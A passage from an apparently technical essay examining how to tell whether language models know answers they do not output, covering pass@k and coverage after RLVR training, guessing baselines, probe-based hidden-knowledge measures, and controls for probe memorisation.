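Here v was the lens direction of the false answer. In the 25 errors where the lens had detected the true answer, deleting v produced the correct answer in 11 cases and a worse answer in three. Deleting a random direction or an unrelated token's direction corrected none of them. As a check on the method, they deleted the true answer's direction on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly. The model no longer gave the true answer on 99 of them, compared with three when a random direction was deleted.

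The 11 corrections are better evidence than the lens ranks because the model produced the right answer once the false one was blocked. But they don't validate the ranks, because the researchers ran this test only on errors where the lens had detected the correct answer, with no comparison group of errors where it hadn't. Blocking the top answer also makes the model output the second-ranked one, whether it knows that answer or is guessing.

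A convincing test would therefore include questions that the model already gets right. If removing some late components changed "Seattle" to "Olympia" but made the model name the wrong capital for Oregon, the removal would have replaced one set of guesses with another. Halawi and colleagues got a good result by this standard when they removed GPT-J's late layers. The model gained 10.3 points on switched labels and lost 1.5 on true ones. A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may store the same information in several places, so deleting one copy can leave its behavior unchanged even if it normally uses that copy.

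## What does one correct answer among many samples show?

Reading a model's intermediate layers requires its weights, but anyone who can send it questions can look for a missing answer by asking the same question repeatedly. If a model asked for the capital of Washington state says Seattle 99 times and Olympia once, it can produce the right answer, but it may be guessing among the state's cities. With enough attempts, almost any guesser will name the right one.

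### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each sample has a 5% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct (pass@k) is 5% for one sample, 40% for ten and 99% for 100. The average pass@k over all the questions in a test is also called coverage.

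Researchers don't know p, so they draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. The standard estimate is:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. As *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) explains, the estimate is the chance that k of the n samples, picked at random without replacement, include at least one success. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 3. There are 120 ways to pick three samples, and 56 of them miss both correct ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula would give 1 − 0.8³ = 49%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

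When k equals n, the estimate is 1 if any sample was correct and 0 if none was. So a question with one correct sample out of 1,024 counts as much as a question where all 1,024 are correct.

### Answers that sampling misses

Pass@k depends on an answer's probability, not its rank. In the Washington example, Olympia ranked second in all three cases, with probabilities of 40%, 28% and 0.1%. Ten samples would include it at least once 99%, 96% and 1% of the time, respectively. At 0.1%, even 1,000 samples would miss it 37% of the time.

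Common sampling settings can exclude such an answer. With a top-p of 0.95, the sampler keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 95%, and discards the rest. If Seattle has 99.9%, it passes that threshold alone, so Olympia never appears, however many samples are drawn. An answer's absence is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know it. Gekhman and colleagues found correct answers that a model seemed to recognise internally but never produced in 1,000 samples.

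### Base models that catch up

The best-known argument from pass@k concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether RLVR gives models new abilities or brings out ones they already had.

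The study compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with RLVR-trained versions of the same models on six sets of maths problems, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to the AIME, a US competition. It also covered programming problems, and maths problems with images, using starting models that already had some further training. It typically used 128 to 1,024 samples per question.

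The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva maths problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 samples (k = 128). The table shows how coverage changed during training for Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 problems kept out of its training. GRPO is a popular RLVR algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones.

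| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already in the base models, and that training made it easier to sample but lost some of the rarer solutions. The trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. For two problems, the base model gave the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more likely solutions.

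The evidence that base models catch up with their trained versions is stronger than the evidence that they overtake them. Three of the six training algorithms compared on the 821 problems finished slightly above the base model at k = 256, scoring 69.2% to 69.7%, and all six did on MATH500, an easier set.

The pattern also holds for plain facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models to answer factual questions without reasoning. They tested the models on different facts, so the training could not have supplied the answers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, rose from 30% to 46%. Given 256 samples, however, the original models could usually produce the answers that training had brought out. One or two samples from a trained model often did as well as 16 or 32 from the original.

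### How often would guessing succeed?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A blind guesser is right once in 1,000 attempts, so its pass@k at 1,024 samples is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ = 64%

On a 30-question exam, the guesser would get credit for about 19 questions, as many as the trained 7B model solved. That doesn't mean the trained model was guessing blindly, but it makes the base model's four-question lead hard to interpret, because two blind guessers would differ by at least four questions about a third of the time.

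The next table compares the guesser with a model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts. As in the earlier examples, we start with a 30% probability that the model has the ability. The last column gives this probability after we see at least one success.

| Samples | Guesser succeeds | Able model succeeds | Likelihood ratio | Probability of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 50 | 96% |
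| 16 | 1.6% | 56% | 35 | 94% |
| 128 | 12% | 99.9% | 8.3 | 78% |
| 1,024 | 64% | 100% | 1.6 | 40% |

As with Hits@k, a success at a large k is weaker evidence than one at a small k. The number of successes is more informative than whether there was at least one, because the able model would average 51 correct answers in 1,024 samples and the guesser only one.

Some tests are much easier to pass by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) examines a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 samples. Guessing at random among the 30 answers would reach 99% with 128 samples.

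Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to check whether they were lucky guesses. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one sample had correct reasoning as well as the correct answer. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model occasionally got right when answering without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model solved seven of these in fewer than 5% of attempts. One case was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one correct chain of reasoning. For the trained model, the result was four out of six.

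The GSM8K result is good evidence that most rare successes on school-level problems aren't lucky guesses. The AIME result is also evidence against pure guessing, but six problems are too few to show that the base model can solve more problems than the trained model.

Judging the reasoning is also harder than it sounds. One of the AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct concerns a town of 900 people and asks how many own all four listed items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel when it subtracts, so it gets the right answer, 73. The method is sound, so the solution is more than a guess, but a strict marker would not accept it.

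### Requiring more than one lucky hit

To account for reliability, Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its samples. If one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first has a pass@10 of 99.9% and the second 50%, but Cover@0.8 is 0% for the first and 50% for the second.

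Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ

At k = 1, every τ has the same weight. At k = 1,024, more than 99% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.5%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model ever succeeds.

The choice of measure changes which training method looks best. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on integration problems after training with each of four algorithms.

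| Training | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| GSPO | 56.1% | 57.7% | 48.0% |

The model trained with GRPO has the highest pass@1, but the models trained with KL-Cov and PPO solve more problems reliably. On five harder sets from another benchmark, the starting model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its samples, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths of them.

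Cover@τ is less useful for deciding whether a rare success reflects ability. With τ at 0.2, a problem solved properly in 5% of attempts counts the same as one solved by luck. A threshold just above the guessing rate, such as 1% for the AIME, would separate the two better, but would require hundreds of samples per problem.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, take the other route and check the reasoning on a large scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is named after the "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the same formula as pass@k but replaces c with d, the number of samples in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct:

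CoT-Pass@K ≈ 1 − C(n − d, K) / C(n, K)

If three of 1,024 samples have the right answer but all three have flawed reasoning, pass@1,024 is 1 and CoT-Pass@1,024 is 0.

The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RLVR-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. The base model caught up as usual on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, which the base model could not have memorised because the problems came out after its training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model solved most problems properly within a few attempts. RLVR training brought no improvement on Minerva.

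An eight-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning, checking each solution several times, and the researchers verified some of its verdicts by hand. They list this reliance on a model as a limitation. The judge's mistakes also matter more when K is large. If it wrongly accepted 5% of flawed solutions, a problem with 20 lucky answers would pass 64% of the time. But such errors would tend to help the model with more flawed solutions, which here was the base model. The result is therefore fair evidence that part of the base model's apparent coverage on the AIME came from luck.

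### Coverage can rise or fall

Research from 2026 suggests that RLVR's effect on coverage varies. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains how coverage can fall. GRPO often samples eight answers per problem, and if the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 92% of those groups of eight contain no correct answer. The problem then provides almost no training signal, while updates from other problems keep changing the model, so the model can lose the rare solution before training ever reinforces it.

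Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times and reports that the losses were concentrated in problems the base model solved in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Pass@256 on these problems fell by 39 percentage points. Keeping the model close to its original behavior on problems with no early success raised overall pass@256 to 73.0%, compared with 69.1% for the base model.

The explanation is plausible, but the data need independent confirmation. The scores for the base model and one training run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, so they don't count as a replication. The appendix also reports an average of 654 lost problems in the vulnerable group but only 201 across all groups, which is impossible if both figures refer to the same problems.

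Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 maths problems and drew 1,024 samples per question. Coverage fell from 27 to 25 of 30 questions on AIME 2024 and rose from 23 to 25 on AIME 2025. The table shows the four questions that account for these changes.

| Exam | Correct samples before training | Correct samples after training |
|---|---|---|
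| AIME 2024 | 3 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 24 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 1 |

A blind guesser would get between one and three correct answers in 1,024 attempts 62% of the time, so only the change from 0 to 24 is clearly more than luck. Neither exam's change is statistically significant in the paper's own test. According to the paper, a question with no successes in 1,024 samples could still have a success rate of up to 0.29%.

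The programming results are easier to interpret. On the 377 competition problems in CodeContests, the base model solved 238 at least once and the maths-trained model 240. A version trained on maths and programming solved 228, losing 22 of the base model's problems and gaining 12 others, even though its pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. Some changes on individual problems were far too large to be luck. On one problem, the base model succeeded in 375 of 1,024 samples, and the version trained on both subjects never did. On another, successes rose from 0 to 74.

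Coverage grew most on BoxNet, a planning task in which the base model rarely succeeded. It rose from 34 to 51 of 100 problems for the maths-trained Qwen model. For Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, trained on the same problems as Qwen, it rose from 16 to 30, although pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that training can widen or narrow coverage just by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has, so a rise in pass@1,024 doesn't prove that the model learned a new one.

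Two other papers offer reasons for the mixed results. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as changing how much the model uses strategies that many problems share. It proves that, once those strategies have specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must reduce success on some problem. If success drops on the hardest problems, the base model must overtake the trained one at large k. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that practice on hard problems widens coverage in unfamiliar subjects, but that in familiar subjects the model can lose more coverage by forgetting easier problems than it gains.

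Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tried to predict the effect of training from the base model. The study distinguishes two properties that researchers can measure before training: whether the model ever produces a complete solution, and whether it can carry out each step when told to. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but on 150 problems that combined them, they produced no correct solution in 64 samples per problem.

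After reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved nothing, but Gemma-3-1B reached a pass@1 of 48%. Before training, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples. When Qu first gave the models 100 examples of combined operations, all three produced some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then improved all three. In this setting, knowing the individual steps was not enough for training to work, but a few correct samples indicated that it could.

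### Programs, proofs and the need for a checker

A rare success was meaningful in Qu's experiment because the checker required every intermediate string to be right, as well as the final one, which made a lucky guess very unlikely. The same applies to a program that has to pass many tests, or a proof in which a computer checks every step. If a guesser had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing such a program on each attempt, its chance of succeeding within 1,024 attempts would be about one in a million, compared with 64% for an AIME answer. One correct program would therefore be strong evidence of ability, while one correct AIME answer would be almost no evidence.

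A program can also reveal the method behind an answer, which a bare number would not. In the CodeContests problem with 375 correct samples, the task is to sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. A correct solution from the base model sorted the list first, which makes the calculation fast enough. Every program from the version trained on both subjects ran out of time.

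This argument depends on the quality of the tests. A program that always prints "no" passes if "no" is the expected output in every test. A model may also have memorised a published solution, in which case the success shows that it stored the solution but not that it could solve a similar problem.

Even when the samples include a correct answer, someone still has to identify it. Choosing the most common answer is the obvious method, but it fails for near misses. If Seattle has a probability of 62% and Olympia, the correct answer, has 28%, drawing more samples makes Seattle more certain to win. Yang and colleagues found that voting over 32 samples improved their models' factual accuracy only marginally.

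Pass@k avoids this problem by assuming a perfect checker, which supplies part of the knowledge. Picking the right answer from 1,024 equally likely candidates takes 10 bits of information, which the checker provides. For the blind AIME guesser, all the knowledge is in the answer key. A checker for a programming problem can be easy to build because people can write tests without knowing the solution, but checking a proposed capital of Washington means looking up the answer.

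Yang and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem by using the answer key only during training. Their trained models then answered questions about other facts with greedy decoding, so nobody had to pick the right answer from a list. The improvement is therefore better evidence of stored knowledge than a high pass@256 would be. The trained models also correctly answered 6% to 13% of the Natural Questions items for which the original had produced no correct answer in 128 samples. The researchers attribute this to deeply suppressed knowledge. But a model choosing at random among 8 to 17 plausible answers would do about as well, and they didn't measure how often their trained models would guess correctly.

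## Do a model's internal states rank answers better than its outputs do?

A model's hidden states may contain information about an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, for instance to separate right answers from wrong ones. The training makes probes more sensitive than lenses, which turn a layer's hidden state into a token ranking, but also harder to interpret. If a probe scores "Olympia" above "Seattle" when the model names Seattle as Washington's capital, the model may have information that its output doesn't show, or the probe may have learned the distinction during its own training.

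Gekhman and colleagues call the first possibility hidden knowledge. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score computed from its internal states ranks the answers better than every score computed from its output probabilities.

### Counting pairs

To compare scores, they pair each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one and count how often the correct answer scores higher:

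K = pairs in the right order / all pairs

Ties count as failures. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. The full definition also averages over phrasings of the question, but the experiment used one phrasing per question.

The table shows their example, in which Gemma 2 9B has to name the company that produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. P(True) is the probability that the model calls an answer correct when asked to judge it.

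| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-corrected probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
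| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. By answer probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the incorrect answers but below "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks below all four, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

K depends only on the order of the scores, so the probe could get 8/8 even though it rated its top answer slightly more likely to be incorrect than correct, with a probability of 0.465. Counting the words each answer shares with the question would also get 8/8 on this example, because it would put both Volvo answers first.

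A random score has an average K of 0.5, so a K somewhat above that can come from an educated guess. In a long list, K can be high even when the correct answer is far from the top. With one correct answer and 200 wrong ones, a score that ranks the correct answer 21st has a K of 0.9.

### The Inside-Out experiment

Gekhman and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess. They left out capital cities, which are easier to guess because there are only about 200 of them.

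For each question, the researchers collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples. They added the gold answer if it was missing, as it was for 64% of questions, and used another language model to mark every candidate as correct or incorrect.

Their probe was a linear classifier that took as input the hidden state after the question and a candidate answer. They trained it on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature. Training on the model's ordinary right and wrong answers instead might have taught the probe to detect whether the model knows a topic, which doesn't help to choose between two answers to the same question.

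The probe had a higher K than all three output scores in each of the 12 combinations of model and relation. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These are relative gaps, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. P(True) was the best output score every time, so the models were better at judging answers than at producing them.

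Most surprisingly, the probe sometimes ranked the gold answer first even though the model never produced it. In 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In about one in eight of those, or 7.2% of all questions, the gold answer had a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. A random order would do this far less often. Judging by the appendix, there were more than 200 different candidates per marriage question, so the gold answer would come first by luck less than 0.5% of the time.

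But a random order is the wrong comparison if gold answers differ from the other candidates in style. The gold answers are tidy names from a database, while 1,000 samples are likely to include some odd or garbled ones. The probe could have learned this distinction in training, because its correct examples were greedy answers and its wrong examples came from high-temperature sampling. Researchers could test this with a version of the shuffled-answer control. They would add the gold answer from a different marriage question, which is just as tidy but wrong, to the candidates and count how often the probe ranks it first. The 7.2% is strong evidence of hidden knowledge only if that rate is much lower.

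### From better rankings to better answers

Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose one of the sampled answers. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

| How the answer is chosen | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
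| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, gold answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

Selecting by probe improved on greedy decoding by 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12%. Choosing the sample with the highest probability achieves more than a third of that gain without a probe. The much larger gain in the fifth row requires someone who already has the gold answer to add it to the list.

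Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from selection, only half a point over choosing by probability. Both can be true because K measures how well the whole list is ordered, while selection depends only on the top-ranked answer. Gemma's samples included a correct answer for about half of the questions, and the probe picked it out less than half the time. Much of Gemma's 57% gap therefore seems to come from better ordering of the candidates rather than from the probe identifying correct answers.

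### Does the probe learn the task itself?

A probe with enough training data can learn a task without much help from the model it reads. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, using the hidden states of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing about grammar helps with random labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

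selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high control score means it could have memorised most of its answers on the real task. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

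*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is too unlike the real task. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. High accuracy on the control therefore shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it did so on the real task.

Memorisation is a limited concern for the Inside-Out result. The paper used a linear probe and removed the test questions from the probe's training data. The same record label can still be the right answer to both a training question and a test question, so the probe could learn that some labels are usually correct. But the probe also beat the output scores on marriages and authors, where answers recur less often.

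Control tasks don't rule out the possibility that a probe relies on general patterns that carry over to new questions. Suppose the hidden state represents how well two names fit together, and the probe learns from its training examples that people tend to marry others from their own country. The probe would then rank a Swedish person's Swedish spouse highly and raise K, even if the model had no record of the marriage.

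The same question arises with *Revealing economic facts* (2025), which trained linear models on hidden states to estimate statistics about companies and regions. With a few dozen labelled examples, the linear models often gave better estimates than the language model's own text, especially for less common statistics. A linear model can't learn the figures for many other regions from so few examples, so most of the information must come from the language model. But that information could be general, such as whether a region is rich or urban, and the linear model could turn it into an estimate. The language model would then hold useful evidence about the statistic without having stored the figure itself.

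### Reading another model's states

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer. As a control, they compared a probe on the target's own states with probes on the states of other models reading the same question. If the other models' states predict the target's errors just as well, the signal isn't specific to the target.

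The probes were scored by AUC, the chance that a question the target gets right receives a higher score than one it gets wrong. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and a random one has an AUC of 0.5. On the full test sets, probes trained on the target's own states had no reliable advantage over probes trained on other models' states. The exception was Gemma, whose own states did better on factual questions. But Gemma's states were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' errors, so they may simply represent questions better.

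Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models made it harder to see a difference between a model's own probe and probes on other models. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe that detects when Llama will succeed also predicts Gemma's success fairly well. They then tested the same trained probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table shows the AUC of the target model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers.

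| Target model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

All four models had an advantage on the trivia disagreements, but none had one in maths. In the main analysis, which left out the 32-billion-parameter model, the advantage was significant for all three models on all three factual datasets. It was near zero in the early layers and became reliable at around layers 10 to 15. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have private information about whether they will recall a fact, whereas any model that reads a maths problem can detect its difficulty.

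The private signal is weak, however. On the trivia disagreements, the figures for Gemma imply an AUC of about 0.50, or chance, for the best outside probe and only 0.53 for Gemma's own probe. The test also handicaps the outside probes, because a probe on Llama's states partly detects when Llama will be right, and on these questions Llama is right exactly when Gemma is wrong. This handicap probably isn't the whole explanation for the gap, since it also applies in maths, where a model's own probe showed no advantage.

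Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used a simpler control, predicting correctness from the question's text and basic features such as its topic. A probe on Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states beat the best of these predictors by only 2.4 percentage points on Kazei's own 784 questions, which is within the noise. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the margin was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, but 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Much of Llama's signal also carried over when Kazei trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on another. The amount of information in hidden states therefore differs widely between model families, so a result from one family may not hold for another.

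Such a signal still doesn't reveal the answer. A probe that reads only the question can predict that a model will get Washington's capital wrong without containing any trace of "Olympia". When Kazei pushed Qwen's hidden states along the direction that predicted correctness, there was no sign that this supplied missing facts. Inside-Out avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same question, but it has no control using another model's states. That control would need a model that doesn't know the facts, since a probe on a model that knows them should rank the answers well.

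### What hidden states add to the output

A probe can also be accurate because it reads information that is already in the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to a baseline classifier that already uses the question, the response, its length and format, the token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated samples. They tested two cybersecurity tasks: answering multiple-choice questions, and recalling the official identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses. The table gives AUC for detecting errors.

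| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Hidden states added least on the recall task, even though their results looked most impressive there. The task left little room for improvement because it counted a response as an error only if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, and for Qwen a classifier given only the identifiers already reached 0.983. The multiple-choice results are more informative, and hidden states did add something there. Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline included its full response as well as the chosen option, so part of the apparent hidden information was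 in text that the first baseline left out.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found a similar overlap in a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for every token. A probe read the model's internal states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic puzzles, before it had stated an answer. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. This is the same kind of measure as K, and because both attempts are at the same puzzle, differences in difficulty can't explain the result. But the estimate comes from only 73 pairs, and a language model trained to judge the visible text did about as well. Once several finished samples were available, the probe added nothing measurable beyond the agreement between them.

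None of these comparisons directly contradicts Inside-Out, because Li and colleagues and Kirin predicted whether a response was correct and did not rank a long list of candidates that included answers the model had never given. But the comparisons show that the size of a hidden-knowledge gap depends on the output score it is measured against. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge by comparison with every possible output score, but they tested only three. They also trained the probe on thousands of labelled answers but used the output scores without any training. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the same labels to combine the three output scores.

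### Knowledge and prediction in multiple choice

On multiple-choice questions, the gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's ranges from large to almost zero. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained two linear probes on the same hidden states. One predicted the correct option, and the other predicted the option the model would choose. When the first probe is right and the model is wrong, they say the model has the knowledge but fails to use it. The table shows some of their results, including the first probe's gain over the model's accuracy in percentage points.

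| Test | Qwen2.5 7B accuracy | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |
| MMLU STEM (science and maths) | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.3% | −0.3 | 75.7% | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| BBQ Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
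| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |

On the science and medical tests, the probe found almost no correct answers that the model had missed. The large gains came from the tests of bias and misconceptions, where a probe may be able to learn patterns specific to the test. In about half of the BBQ questions, the right answer is "undetermined" because the text doesn't give enough information. Across the two BBQ tests, Llama chose that option in 13% to 27% of cases, and the probe chose it in 38% to 51%. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama overrides its knowledge with a preference for definite answers. But a probe trained on labelled BBQ questions could also learn to choose "undetermined" more often. Raising that option's output score by a fixed amount, set on the same training questions, would show how much of the 29-point gain requires hidden states.

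Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, found the same split between tests in 12 models from five families. The researchers used 50 labelled questions to find the average difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers, and scored each new answer by how far its state lies in that direction:

v = average state of correct answers − average state of incorrect answers

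score = h · v

On ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU, this score was less accurate than the model's own choice of a lettered option in all 36 combinations of model and test, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. But in 34 of the 36 it beat cloze scoring, an output score that rates each option by how probable its text is as a continuation of the question. A researcher who used only cloze scoring would therefore have found "hidden knowledge" in almost every combination, even though the model's letter choices were more accurate than this score in all of them.

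TruthfulQA was again the exception. The hidden-state score beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. But a direction computed from the answers alone, without the questions, recovered 96% of the hidden-state score's accuracy, so most of the advantage comes from the text of the answer. Some of this may still be knowledge. The answer-only direction also separated true from false statements without further training, so it isn't just a cue peculiar to TruthfulQA. The advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the outputs of larger models come to match the information the direction captures.

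Park and colleagues also tried to close the gap with KAPPA, a method that shifts the hidden state so that the probe for the model's choice gives the same scores as the probe for the correct answer. This raised accuracy, and they report that it helped even with only a tenth of the training data. The gain confirms that the correct-answer probe's predictions can steer the model, but it doesn't show that the model knew the answers. KAPPA would make the model give whatever answer that probe scored highest, including one the probe had learned from the labels. There is better evidence that the model knew the answers in the result that a version trained only on multiple choice also improved answers written without options, where a habit such as choosing "undetermined" would help less.

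## Can contrast-consistent search find what a model knows without labels?

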